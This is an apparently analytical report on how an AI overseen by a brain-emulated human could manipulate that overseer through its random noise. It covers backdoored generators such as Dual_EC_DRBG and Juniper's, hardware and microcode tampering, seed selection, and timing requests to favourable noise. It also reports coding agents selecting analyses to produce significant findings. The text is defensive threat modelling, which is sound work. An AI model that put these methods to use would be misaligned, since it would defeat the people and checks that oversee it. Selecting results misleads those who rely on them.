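If a person chose purely at random, picking one option with probability 0.2, their answers to the same information shown twice would differ 32 percent of the time. If the choice depended entirely on what the person saw, the two answers would never differ. The real figures fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson attribute about 14 percent of the variability (uncertainty range 5 to 29 percent) to consistent responses to the information on screen, which leaves up to 86 percent as random.

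The 86 percent is an upper limit because it includes the effects of where people looked, whether they were fidgeting and what they remembered from earlier games. In tests on simulated data, the method also underestimated the consistent part by about a third. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019) also allows that variation between trials can come from shifts in attention or rules of thumb, as well as from noisy neurons.

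Experimenters also cannot restore a person's brain to its state at the first trial, so the second answer may differ because the person is now tired, bored or distracted, and not because a synapse randomly failed. Restoring an emulation and changing only the seed would remove those other differences. The human figures therefore probably overstate how much the random draws alone could change one answer from a given starting state. Over hours or days, though, the draws would also influence what the emulated person remembered and thought about, so their effect would build up.

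People also seem to limit the effects of their own noise by updating imprecise beliefs only under certain conditions, which prevents some unwarranted changes of mind (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, 2022, *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*). In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023), people in a more volatile environment chose more variably but learned more precisely. An overseen AI that could make a situation look unstable might therefore increase the role of chance in the overseer's choices, though nobody has tested this.

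### How few neurons can change a report

A single draw affects one synapse, so it also matters how many neurons must change to alter behaviour. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues measured this in mice in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020). They made neurons light-sensitive in the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch, and trained the mice to lick a spout when they felt those neurons being activated. The team used a laser to target individual neurons, varying the number from 5 to 200.

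A mouse brain has millions of neurons, but the mice began to notice activity in only about 14 of them. At about 22 neurons, near the middle of the range, each additional neuron raised the chance of a lick by roughly 5 percentage points. At about 37, the mice responded at close to their maximum rate.

Other researchers trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the same area, then made a single neuron fire a short burst. This induced a response in about 5 percent of trials on average. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (2021) notes that this weak effect appears in the cortex but not in the thalamus. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron could also help a rat detect a real touch.

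In these experiments, it took far more spikes to change what an animal reported than to change a network's activity. In the simulated cortex, one extra spike altered the later activity of the whole network. In the mice, each activated neuron fired about ten times, so the smallest group they could detect produced about 140 spikes in a short burst. The mice had also spent many sessions learning to notice such bursts, and they improved with practice. An untrained brain would presumably miss most of them.

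Inhibition helps explain the gap. As Dalgleish and colleagues activated more neurons, the surrounding network became less active, which kept overall activity close to its usual level. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment on mouse visual cortex in which stimulating one cell activated only 20 of 1,152 other pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type. Inhibition can keep the network's total activity steady even while the exact pattern of spikes changes completely.

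The effect of a few neurons also varies with the animal's state and what else it is sensing, according to *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024). A supplier who wanted to exploit a small group of neurons would need to know which ones mattered at that moment. If the supplier did know, changing several hundred draws at those neurons' synapses might be enough to affect what the emulated person noticed. This is a guess based on mice trained on a very simple task, and no experiment has tested whether a considered judgement could be changed this way.

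### Removing the noise

The emulation's builders could prevent attacks through the random draws by removing the draws. They could replace each random synapse with its deterministic, averaged version, or keep the random synapses and give them the same fixed list of numbers in every run.

Chaos makes it more plausible that a brain emulation could work without random draws. A brain might need irregular activity, for example to try out different interpretations of ambiguous evidence, but a chaotic network produces irregular activity by itself. Some theorists have proposed networks that compute with probabilities this way, where each part uses the activity of the others as its noise. Simulations by Nolte and colleagues give the idea some support. Without fresh noise, a tiny disturbance eventually led to differences about as large as those in the noisy version.

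The same chaos also makes computer rounding a problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A large emulation would run on many processors, and a neuron's inputs might arrive in a different order each time. The order of addition could then change the neuron's voltage very slightly, even if the program used no random numbers.

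Nolte and colleagues changed the network's course with a one-picoampere pulse, which they describe as close to the limit of what NEURON's calculations could register. They did not test rounding errors, which are smaller still in ordinary scientific software, about one part in 10¹⁶, and so would take longer to show. If small differences grew tenfold every 50 milliseconds, such an error would reach full size in 16 × 50 = 800 milliseconds. The true rate is uncertain, and some errors would die out before they changed a spike, but an overseer would think about a question for minutes, which leaves plenty of time. Anyone who controlled the number of processors or the order of their messages could use either as a substitute for the seed.

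The usual checks on simulators would not reveal whether somebody had chosen one run over another. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* tested its software by simulating ten seconds of cortical activity, discarding the first second, and comparing firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes with those from a trusted simulation. This is a sensible test of whether a program models the circuit properly, but two runs can pass it and still follow different paths.

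Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. The same state and input will then always give the same result. But the overseen AI supplies part of the input. If it had a copy of the emulation, it could try many harmless rewordings of a request until one happened to win approval. In a chaotic network, even an extra comma could change the result, just as a new seed could. Removing the noise would make this search easier, because a rewording that worked on the copy would also work on the real overseer.

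Removing the noise could also change the person. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained small artificial neural networks with and without random noise in their internal activity. The networks learned how strongly each of eight symbols predicted which of two actions would earn a reward. The researchers then fixed the connections and gave the networks a new task that required combining evidence from a sequence of different symbols.

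The networks without noise relied only on the first symbol. Those with noise combined the symbols and chose correctly 87 percent of the time, close to the best possible score of 92 percent. When Findling and Wyart removed the noise after training, accuracy fell sharply. In a second task, one of two options paid off 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, until the odds switched halfway through. The noisy networks adapted quickly to the switch, and removing their noise slowed this adaptation.

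Not all noise was useful in this way. When the researchers trained other networks with noise in the input, or by switching units off at random, removing the disturbance afterwards improved their accuracy. Small artificial networks are also very different from a human brain. Still, a brain develops with noise, and its connections may depend on it. An emulation without noise might be slower to change its mind when circumstances changed, which would be a serious fault in an overseer.

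Averaged synapses could also reduce fidelity in a simpler way, because they can make neurons fire too rarely. The builders could adjust the model to correct its firing rates, but they would then have to show that the adjusted model still thought like the original person. Keeping the noise and protecting its source seems safer, at least until someone can compare noisy and noise-free versions of the same brain.

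### Close calls and clear ones

Many models of decision-making add up evidence for each option, along with noise, until one option's total reaches a threshold. In a related model, two groups of neurons each excite themselves and suppress the other until one group dominates. In both, noise affects the choice most while the options are nearly level. Once one option is well ahead, a small push toward the other rarely changes the result.

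The card task gives a way to put numbers on this. If every card adds evidence μ for the correct deck and independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, then after n cards the evidence has grown to nμ but the noise only to σ√n. The chance that the noise reverses the choice is:

P(reversal) = Φ(−√n · μ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Suppose each card adds half as much evidence as noise, so μ/σ = 0.5.

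| Cards | Evidence divided by noise | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31 percent |
| 4 | 1 | 16 percent |
| 16 | 2 | 2.3 percent |
| 36 | 3 | 0.1 percent |

These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the random numbers. Someone who could choose among many seeds would be able to reverse a choice more often, but would still need to try many more seeds in the last row than in the first. Drugowitsch and colleagues found the same trend in their data, with fewer suboptimal choices as the number of cards grew. But they designed their decks to be hard to tell apart, so their error rates do not show how many of an overseer's real decisions would be close.

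If an AI system openly asked to copy itself to an outside server, and the overseer had firm instructions to refuse, hardly any random seed should lead the overseer to agree. If the overseer had to decide whether an ambiguous test result justified delaying a release, many seeds might lead to each answer. Long deliberation would help only if it brought in new evidence. Going over the same evenly balanced arguments would leave the choice just as close and give the noise more time to affect it.

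A clear decision can also depend on an earlier step that could have gone either way. Suppose an overseer is reviewing a long program with one dangerous line. The overseer will reject the program if they notice the line, but when they are tired, whether they notice it may be nearly a matter of chance, much like whether a mouse detects 20 active neurons. An attacker would only need to find a run in which the overseer misses the line, without changing the overseer's mind about dangerous code.

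## How a random number generator is backdoored

An attacker must first know or influence the random draws to get the run in which the overseer misses the dangerous line. One way is to supply a backdoored generator, such as Dual_EC_DRBG. Its backdoor can be explained exactly from its mathematics, and an intruder later took over the backdoor in one company's version and went unnoticed for three years.

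### Dual_EC_DRBG step by step

The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even when s has 256 bits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

Dual_EC_DRBG has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s. At each step it calculates:

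output = x(sQ), without its top 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Here x(sQ) means the x-coordinate of the point sQ. Whoever chooses P and Q can arrange to know a number d for which P = dQ. That number is the backdoor, because:

d·(sQ) = s·(dQ) = sP

The output almost gives away the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, set out what an attacker who sees 30 of the 32 bytes has to do:

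1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each one, use the curve's equation to find the matching point. There may be two, but they differ only in sign, which makes no difference to the result.
3. Multiply the point by d and take the x-coordinate, which gives a candidate for the next state.
4. Run the generator from each candidate and keep the one that matches the next output.

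An ordinary computer can do this very quickly. The attacker can then calculate every later output, though not the earlier ones. To do the same, someone who knows P and Q but not d would have to solve the mathematical problem that elliptic-curve encryption generally relies on for its security.

A toy version of the same trick uses powers instead of curve points, as does the notation in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues. All results are remainders after division by 23. Let Q = 2 and d = 3, so P = 2³ = 8. A state s gives the output 2^s and the next state 8^s. The attacker sees only the output and cubes it to get the next state.

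| State | Output | Output cubed | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4,096, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 64, remainder 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 13 | 2,197, remainder 12 | 12 |

After seeing the 16, the attacker knows that the next state is 2 and that the next output will be 2² = 4. The toy example drops no bits, so the attacker has nothing to guess. Anyone could find d here by trying small powers of 2 until one gave 8. The real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, too many for such a search.

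### How the backdoor changed hands

NIST published the generator in a 2006 standard, with its own values for P and Q. Brown and Vanstone had already described the algorithm in a patent and proposed using it for key escrow, in which an authorised party keeps a way to read encrypted messages. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned publicly that whoever chose the points could know d. The generator still stayed in the standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries.

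In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that strongly implied the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the weakness on purpose. The article did not name the generator, but it described a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers found a flaw in 2007. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the generator.

The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible. The leaked documents and the odd design suggest that the NSA kept the matching d, but nobody has published the number. Dahiya and colleagues treat the NSA's backdoor as fact, while Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues write only that people widely believe it, in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2016).

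The case of Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, is better documented in some ways. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the software of its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own Q. In 2013 it assured customers that this was safe, partly because a conventional generator processed the output before anything else used it.

Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the conventional generator never ran. The loop that should have called it shared a counter with another routine, which had already set the counter to the value that ends the loop. The devices therefore used raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The 2008 release also lengthened the random values that a device sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs about 26 bytes, so the old values would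 have been too short.

In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. They also changed the answer that the generator's self-test expected, so the test still passed. Juniper shipped the new Q until December 2015, when it announced finding unauthorised code. To check that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted connections from recorded traffic. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. The company agreed to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' results.

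Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company chose its original Q, or whether anyone held the matching d. The intruder's identity is also unknown. The attack required four of the 2008 changes, which would fit a deliberate plan. But as far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the changes, and carelessness could explain the faulty loop.

The intruder had to change only a few constants, because everything else the attack needed was already in place. The new output looked just as random as the old, so no test of the numbers could have revealed the switch. The same could happen to an emulation whose builders kept a backdoor for a good reason, such as reconstructing the noise after an incident. An overseen AI that could edit the source code might replace Q with a point of its own. This would transfer the builders' access to the AI, and they might not find out until they tried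 to use it.

### The general theory

In 2015 Dodis and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a backdoored generator. A set-up algorithm chooses public constants pk and a secret key sk. The generator then turns each state into an output r and a new state:

(r, s′) = G_pk(s)

To test ordinary security, an outsider who knows pk receives either a series of outputs or truly random numbers and has to tell which. Let D be any method of telling them apart that finishes within a time limit t. The generator is secure to within δ if, for every such D:

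|Pr(D reports "generator" given outputs) − Pr(D reports "generator" given random numbers)| ≤ δ

A backdoored generator meets this standard against outsiders but fails against whoever holds sk. Depending on the design, the holder may be able to recognise its output, recover its current state or calculate one output from another. Dual_EC_DRBG lets the holder recover its state with certainty, but it isn't a very good backdoored generator because its output is slightly biased, which gives an outsider an advantage of about 1/100 from a single number.

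Dodis and colleagues showed how to build a better backdoor by proving that backdoored generators are equivalent to a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can read it. The encrypted messages must look like random bits to everyone else. A saboteur can build a generator that uses such a scheme to make a fresh key and an encrypted copy of it. The generator releases the encrypted copy as its random number and keeps the key as its next state. The saboteur can then decrypt the random number with the private key to learn that state.

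Conversely, a backdoored generator can serve as an encryption scheme. The sender transmits the generator's output to encode a 1 and truly random bits to encode a 0, and only the holder of sk can tell which is which.

This equivalence gives a practical reason to prefer simple generators. Philox, Threefry and AES scramble their input with a shared key, and nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from scrambling alone. Degabriele and colleagues conclude that a generator built only from such parts is less likely to hide a backdoor. Generators based on number theory deserve more suspicion. *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, by Davis, Green and colleagues, studies an internationally standardised generator based on RSA encryption and concludes that any backdoor in it would have to exploit RSA's algebraic structure.

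None of this makes Philox safe against an overseen AI. The theory assumes that the attacker doesn't know the seed and that outsiders can't break the generator, and Philox was not designed to resist attack.

Degabriele and colleagues found that backdoors can be more powerful than the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. In one of their designs, each output is an encryption of the current state, and the state changes by a rule that only the backdoor's holder can reverse. The holder can therefore use one output to compute the whole sequence, back to the beginning. An outsider who stole the current state still couldn't reconstruct earlier outputs, so the generator would pass a strict security review.

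Degabriele and colleagues also studied generators that regularly mix in fresh randomness from outside. In a simple backdoored version, the backdoor's holder can use one output to work out everything the generator did between two refreshes. A more elaborate version stores snapshots of its earlier states and leaks them in encrypted form, so the holder can work back through several refreshes. The snapshots take up room, so a generator with a small state can't leak many of them. An attacker can't steer an emulation through draws it has already used, but could use those draws to work out what the emulated brain has been doing. Degabriele and colleagues leave open how far past a refresh a backdoor could predict later outputs, which matters more for steering an overseer.

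### Cleaning up a suspect generator's output

If builders can't replace a suspect generator, they might try to destroy any backdoor by passing its output through a hash function, which turns its input into a scrambled value that nobody can practically reverse. Dodis and colleagues proved that this fails if the saboteur knew the hash function when designing the generator.

The saboteur encrypts the generator's state. Before releasing each number, the generator hashes it and checks whether the first bit of the hash matches the next bit of the encrypted state. If not, it tries another number, needing two attempts on average for each number it releases. If the encrypted state is 1,000 bits long, the saboteur can recover it by hashing 1,000 outputs and reading the first bit of each hash. The saboteur then decrypts the state and can predict all later numbers.

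The builders can prevent this by hashing the number together with a salt, a random value they choose after the generator's design is final. This works even if the saboteur later learns the salt, because the generator can no longer adapt its output to it.

Combining the outputs with a secret string is not enough if the builders use the same string every time. Suppose they use XOR, which flips an output bit wherever the string has a 1. If the string's first bit is 1, two neighbouring outputs that began with 0 and 1 will begin with 1 and 0 instead. Their first bits still differ, so a generator can leak its state through the differences between neighbouring outputs.

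*Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, by Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023), extends the theory to pairs of generators that may both have backdoors.

| Treatment of the output | Does it disarm the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Hash that the saboteur knew in advance | No |
| Hash with a salt chosen after the generator was designed | Yes, if the hash is close to ideal |
| XOR with a fixed secret string | No |
| Keyed scrambling function with a secret key | Yes, but a trusted one could replace the generator |
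| XOR of two generators' outputs | No |
| Hash of two generators' outputs together | Yes, if the hash is close to ideal |

The condition about the hash is hard to remove. Ball and colleagues proved that standard proof methods cannot derive the security of any salted scheme for a single generator from the usual kind of testable assumption. Salted schemes probably work in practice, but their security has weaker theoretical support than that of most cryptography.

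For an emulation, when the hash is chosen matters most. If an overseen AI writes both the generator and the clean-up code, it knows the hash in advance and the protection fails. The builders would have to freeze the generator first and then choose a salt that the AI could not influence. Hashing every draw would take a lot of computation, but hashing each seed would take very little. A public salt would not help if the AI knew the seed, since it could calculate the hashed numbers itself.

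### Why statistical tests cannot certify a generator

A statistical test looks for patterns that random numbers should rarely show, such as too many ones or too few long runs. NIST's suite contains 15 of these tests, each of which is one possible method D in the formal definition. No D that runs in a reasonable time can tell the outputs of a well-designed backdoored generator from random numbers, so the generator also passes the suite. Adding more tests does not help unless one of them uses the secret key.

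Tests can't detect a stolen or hand-picked seed either, because the numbers it gives are exactly those that an honest generator should produce.

A failed test is evidence of crude tampering, but not proof. NIST's suite is designed to reject about 1 percent of truly random samples, so a good generator needs to pass only 980 out of 1,000 runs.

### Tampered noise in machine learning

The attack by Dahiya and colleagues is an example of substitution, and it comes closer to the threat to an emulation than Dual_EC_DRBG does. Their target was randomised smoothing, a method for measuring how far someone could alter an image before a classifier changed its answer. The method adds random noise to the image thousands of times and counts the answers. If the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius, within which no alteration should change the answer, is:

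R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose there are only two answers and σ is 0.25. If the leading answer appears 90 percent of the time, R is 0.32. If tampered noise raises that to 99 percent, R becomes 0.58, although the classifier has not changed.

The tested attacks altered NumPy's random number generator. To draw a number from a bell curve, NumPy takes 64 random bits and uses eight to choose a slice of the curve, one to set the sign, and the rest to choose a position within the slice. The most effective attack changed only the sign bit. Its crudest version made every negative number positive.

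The factor of 81 comes from this crude version, on the worst-affected of 500 test images. Among the images on which the classifier's answer stayed the same, the radius at least doubled for 18 percent and shrank for 24 percent. The classifier also lost 87 of its 374 correct answers. With a milder version that changed every fifth negative number, it lost only 11, but one radius still grew by a factor of 18.

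NIST's tests missed the milder version only when the samples were short. Half the numbers are negative, so changing every fifth negative number alters a tenth of all numbers. A sample of a million bits holds 15,625 numbers, so it has about 1,560 too few ones. The count of ones typically varies by 500 by chance, so the shortfall is about three times the usual variation. The test that counts ones should pass about 29 percent of such samples, and in the experiment it passed 299 out of 1,000. In a sample of 100 bits, the minimum that NIST recommends for this test, the expected shortfall is less than a fifth of one bit, which is too little for the test to detect.

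With a million bits per sample, three tests caught every version of the attack. They check the number of ones, the running total, and the number of runs (unbroken stretches of identical bits). Pass rates for the two hardest versions to detect fell clearly only above 100,000 bits, so tests that use short default samples can miss them.

Testing the finished bell-curve numbers worked better than testing the raw bits. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample fits a normal distribution, needed only 5,000 numbers to detect every version of the sign attack. It missed one mild attack that pulled some numbers closer to the average and inflated the radius by up to six times (p = 0.045, against a threshold of 0.01). Over many repeated runs, six normality tests all eventually detected that attack, but one of them also failed the untampered generator when the samples reached 100,000 numbers.

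An emulation's builders should therefore test the numbers in the form the simulated neurons receive, and use large samples. But these attacks altered a fixed share of all the noise, whereas someone trying to sway one decision might need to change very few draws. Suppose a supplier altered 1,000 of the 10¹⁴ draws in one second, all in the same direction. The number of draws below one half normally varies by about five million, so a test of that total could not detect the change. Running enough tests would also be difficult. Dahiya and colleagues note that NIST's suite takes hours, which rules out checking the noise continuously as a machine-learning system uses it.

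### Tampering in hardware

Builders who distrust software might take random numbers from the processor instead, but somebody could tamper with the processor too. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how a dishonest factory could weaken a generator without adding components. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a transistor can fix its output permanently at 0 or 1. The wiring looks the same, so inspectors who compare photographs of the chip with its design are unlikely to notice.

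The researchers applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage encrypts a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, and both should contain physical randomness. The modified version fixes the key and all but n bits of the counter. The output still looks random because it is encrypted, but it depends on only n unknown bits. With n = 32, the numbers passed NIST's randomness tests, although an attacker would have to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities.

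The chip's own self-test also failed to detect the sabotage. It feeds the circuit a fixed input and compares a short checksum of the result with the expected value, but a saboteur can choose the values of the bits they hold constant so that the checksum still matches. Becker and colleagues modified a design, not Intel's actual chips, and in 2013 they knew of no hardware sabotage of this kind outside research.

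An attacker can sometimes change a processor's random numbers without access to the factory. Processors run some instructions using microcode, internal software that the manufacturer can update. Google researchers found that AMD processors did not properly check who had written an update. In a demonstration posted by the security site Openwall (2025), they changed RDRAND, an instruction that requests a random number, so that it always returned 4. They also made it mark the number as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, a precaution an attacker would have no reason to take.

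The attack requires a high level of access to the machine, which an AI that administers an emulation's servers might well have. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects five generations of AMD's Zen processors, and a complete fix requires updating the computer's start-up firmware, not just its operating system.

Random number hardware can also fail without an attacker. In October 2025 AMD confirmed that RDSEED, a similar instruction meant for seeds, returned zero too often on its Zen 5 processors while reporting success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the instruction but not the 64-bit one, and AMD has since released fixes. If an emulation used these values directly as draws, each zero would fall below any release probability and make the synapse release its transmitter. If it used them as seeds, zero would be an attacker's obvious first guess. Builders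 who later found such a fault might be unable to tell whether anyone had exploited it.

### What a backdoor like Dual_EC_DRBG's would give an overseen AI

This type of backdoor works only for someone who sees some of the generator's output. Juniper's devices sent 32 raw bytes across the network at the start of each connection, but an emulation wouldn't normally reveal its draws. Someone watching a synapse would learn at most one bit per draw, which is whether it fell above or below the release probability. Dual_EC_DRBG's backdoor needs about 26 bytes from a single output. An AI could still get those bytes if the emulation wrote raw numbers to its logs, or used the same generator for neural noise and network messages. Checkoway and colleagues suggest using separate generators for different purposes, and hashing any random value before revealing it.

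Dual_EC_DRBG is far too slow to supply 10¹⁴ draws a second. A saboteur would more plausibly use a generator of this type to produce seeds and a fast generator, such as Philox, to make the draws. Anyone who knew a seed could then compute every draw until the next seed.

Under this arrangement, if the builders published each seed after use so that outsiders could check the run, they could give away the next one. A published 32-byte seed that came straight from Dual_EC_DRBG would contain all the bytes the attack needs. The holder of d could calculate the next seed before the emulation used it, while everyone else would see only an accurate record of past seeds.

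Even then, the AI could predict the numbers but not control them, because the generator's state determines the next number whether or not the AI knows d. To exploit its predictions, the AI would have to choose its questions to the overseer, or their timing, to suit the upcoming noise. This would help only if it could also predict how the emulated brain would respond. To choose the numbers themselves, it would need access to the seed, the code or the hardware.

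## From control of the noise to control of a decision

An overseen AI that can predict the draws but not change them has to wait for noise that favours it. If the decision is a close call, it won't wait long. Suppose that an emulated overseer, asked at a random moment, would approve a certain request with probability p = 0.3. If the AI can compare n independent moments before it asks, the chance that at least one of them would lead to approval is:

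P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten moments, the chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If p were 0.001, ten moments would give only a 1 percent chance, and the AI would have to compare about 3,000 moments to reach 95 percent.

The formula assumes that the moments are independent, which may overstate the AI's control. The rat circuit's activity lost all resemblance to its earlier course in under half a second, but tiredness, mood and recent memories change much more slowly. An emulation might therefore give the same answer at nearly all of ten moments in the same afternoon.

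An AI with no forecast could ask again after each refusal. With p = 0.3, it would get 2.3 refusals on average before its first approval, which would look suspicious to anyone who read the record. A forecast lets the AI get approval on its first attempt.

To do this, the AI must know the coming draws and have a forward model, a program that computes how the overseer would respond to a given request under given noise. The forward model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it correctly predicts 80 percent of approvals and 80 percent of refusals. If asking would lead to approval at 30 out of 100 moments, the model marks 24 of those as favourable and wrongly marks 14 of the other 70. An AI that asks at a marked moment therefore has a 24/38, or 63 percent, chance of approval, up from 30 percent. With p = 0.001, the same model raises the chance only to 0.4 percent, because nearly all the marked moments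 are false alarms.

### Choosing among honest seeds

A supplier who can choose the seed does not have to wait for a good moment. It can run the emulation with one seed after another until the overseer gives the answer it wants. This takes 1/p trial runs on average, and about 3/p for a 95 percent chance of success. It also requires some freedom of choice, which is easiest to count in bits:

bits of choice = log₂(1/p)

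To get an outcome that would naturally occur once in 1,000 runs, a supplier needs to control about 10 bits of the seed. If outsiders fixed all but 10 bits of a long seed, the supplier could still try 1,024 seeds and would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. With 12 free bits, the chance would be 98 percent.

A small seed limits what selection can achieve. NEST's single seed allows about 2.1 billion noise sequences, so probably none of them produces an outcome with a natural probability of one in a trillion. With a 128-bit seed, the supplier could afford to test only a tiny fraction of the possible seeds, so its budget would be the limit.

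The number of trials also depends on how often the supplier can choose a seed. Suppose it wants ten approvals in a row, each with probability 0.3. If one seed has to cover all ten decisions, a random seed succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, and the search takes about 170,000 trials. If the supplier can choose a new seed before each decision, it needs about 33 trials in total. Changing seeds often therefore helps an attacker who chooses them.

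Research by AI agents is an example of selection with untouched data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents could look at the data before deciding what to test, and they reported a statistically significant result 54 to 98 percent of the time, whereas a test chosen in advance would have given one about 5 percent of the time.

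Selection can happen without bad intent. When Gunsilius and colleagues used real data on immigration and support for welfare, the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Similarly, an operator who restarted an emulation whenever the overseer seemed confused would be selecting seeds, perhaps without realising it.

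### The statistical trace of selection

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also gives its other common name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely x is under P than under Q. An inspector who sees x can treat this ratio as evidence that the source was P. Relative entropy is the average of the ratio's natural logarithm when the source is P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is measured in nats, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

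Let Q be honest noise, and let A be the set of noise patterns that lead to the outcome the supplier wants. Honest noise falls in A with probability p. A supplier who throws away every pattern outside A leaves the rest in their original proportions, so each remaining pattern becomes 1/p times as likely:

P(x) = Q(x)/p for every x in A

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then 1/p for every pattern the supplier might use. The average of a constant is the constant itself, so:

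D(P‖Q) = ln(1/p) = −ln p

Kozma and Samotij (2021) prove this result in *Lower tails via relative entropy* and use it to study rare events in random networks. For an outcome with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000, the result gives 6.9 nats, which is the 10 bits of choice expressed in different units.

Suppose two synapses each release transmitter with probability 0.5, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. A supplier who forces both synapses to release makes that pattern four times as likely, so the relative entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

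The result also holds for a pseudorandom generator. If an honest seed is equally likely to be any of N values, and a fraction p of them give the desired outcome, a selected seed is equally likely to be any of those pN values. The relative entropy between the two distributions is ln N − ln(pN), which is again −ln p.

Among all distributions confined to A, the one made by discarding all honest noise outside A has the smallest relative entropy to honest noise, so no method that guarantees the outcome can depart less from it. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain text from scanned documents, proves this in its appendix. A supplier who wrote the noise by hand could therefore do no better than one who picked a seed.

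The average draw also departs very little from honest noise. Kozma and Samotij show that, for independent yes-or-no draws, the relative entropies of the individual draws add up to no more than the total relative entropy. If a total of 6.9 nats is spread over the 10¹⁴ draws in one second of simulated time, the average draw departs from honest noise by at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats, which is too little to detect by checking how often each synapse releases.

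An inspector who knew which outcome the supplier wanted could detect tampering more easily. If the overseer gave an approval that had a 1-in-1,000 chance under honest noise, the odds that the supplier had selected the noise would rise by a factor of up to 1,000. But to calculate that chance, the inspector would need to know how often the overseer approves the same request from the same state.

### Why the noise does not average out

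Untampered noise mostly averages out across a brain's many synapses. If n synapses each release with probability r, the number of releases has a mean of nr and a standard deviation of √(nr(1 − r)). For 10,000 synapses with a release probability of 0.1, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only 30. The obvious objection to substitution is that a few altered draws might seem certain to disappear in the average too.

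But this makes the total easier for an attacker to shift. If a supplier changes 90 failures into releases, which is fewer than 1 percent of the draws, the total rises by three standard deviations. Unaltered noise would produce a total that high only about 0.15 percent of the time.

Independent changes mostly cancel because some raise the total and others lower it. If the supplier replaced 90 draws with 90 fresh honest ones, the total would typically change by about 4, in either direction. Coordinated changes all push the same way, so their effect grows in proportion to their number. The supplier needs to alter a smaller share of the draws in a larger population. Among a million synapses, the standard deviation is 300, so altering 900 draws, or 0.09 percent, has the same effect relative to the noise.

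The cost in relative entropy is small too. If the supplier scatters the 90 changes at random, it in effect raises each synapse's release probability from 0.1 to 0.109. For one synapse, the formula gives:

0.109 · ln(0.109/0.1) + 0.891 · ln(0.891/0.9) ≈ 0.00044 nats

Over 10,000 synapses this comes to about 4.4 nats. A bell-curve approximation, half the square of the number of standard deviations, gives 4.5. Selecting a seed that gives a total of at least 1,090 would take about 6.5 nats. Selection takes more because it guarantees that total, while raising the probabilities only moves the average to 1,090, so the total still falls short about half the time.

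If an overseer's choice depended on this total, the shift could make a reversal much more likely. In the card example, honest noise had a 0.1 percent chance of reversing a choice after 36 cards, when the evidence was three standard deviations from zero. Shifting the total by three standard deviations against the evidence would raise that chance to 50 percent.

The tampering by Dahiya and colleagues survived averaging over 10,000 noise samples per image, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the samples share.

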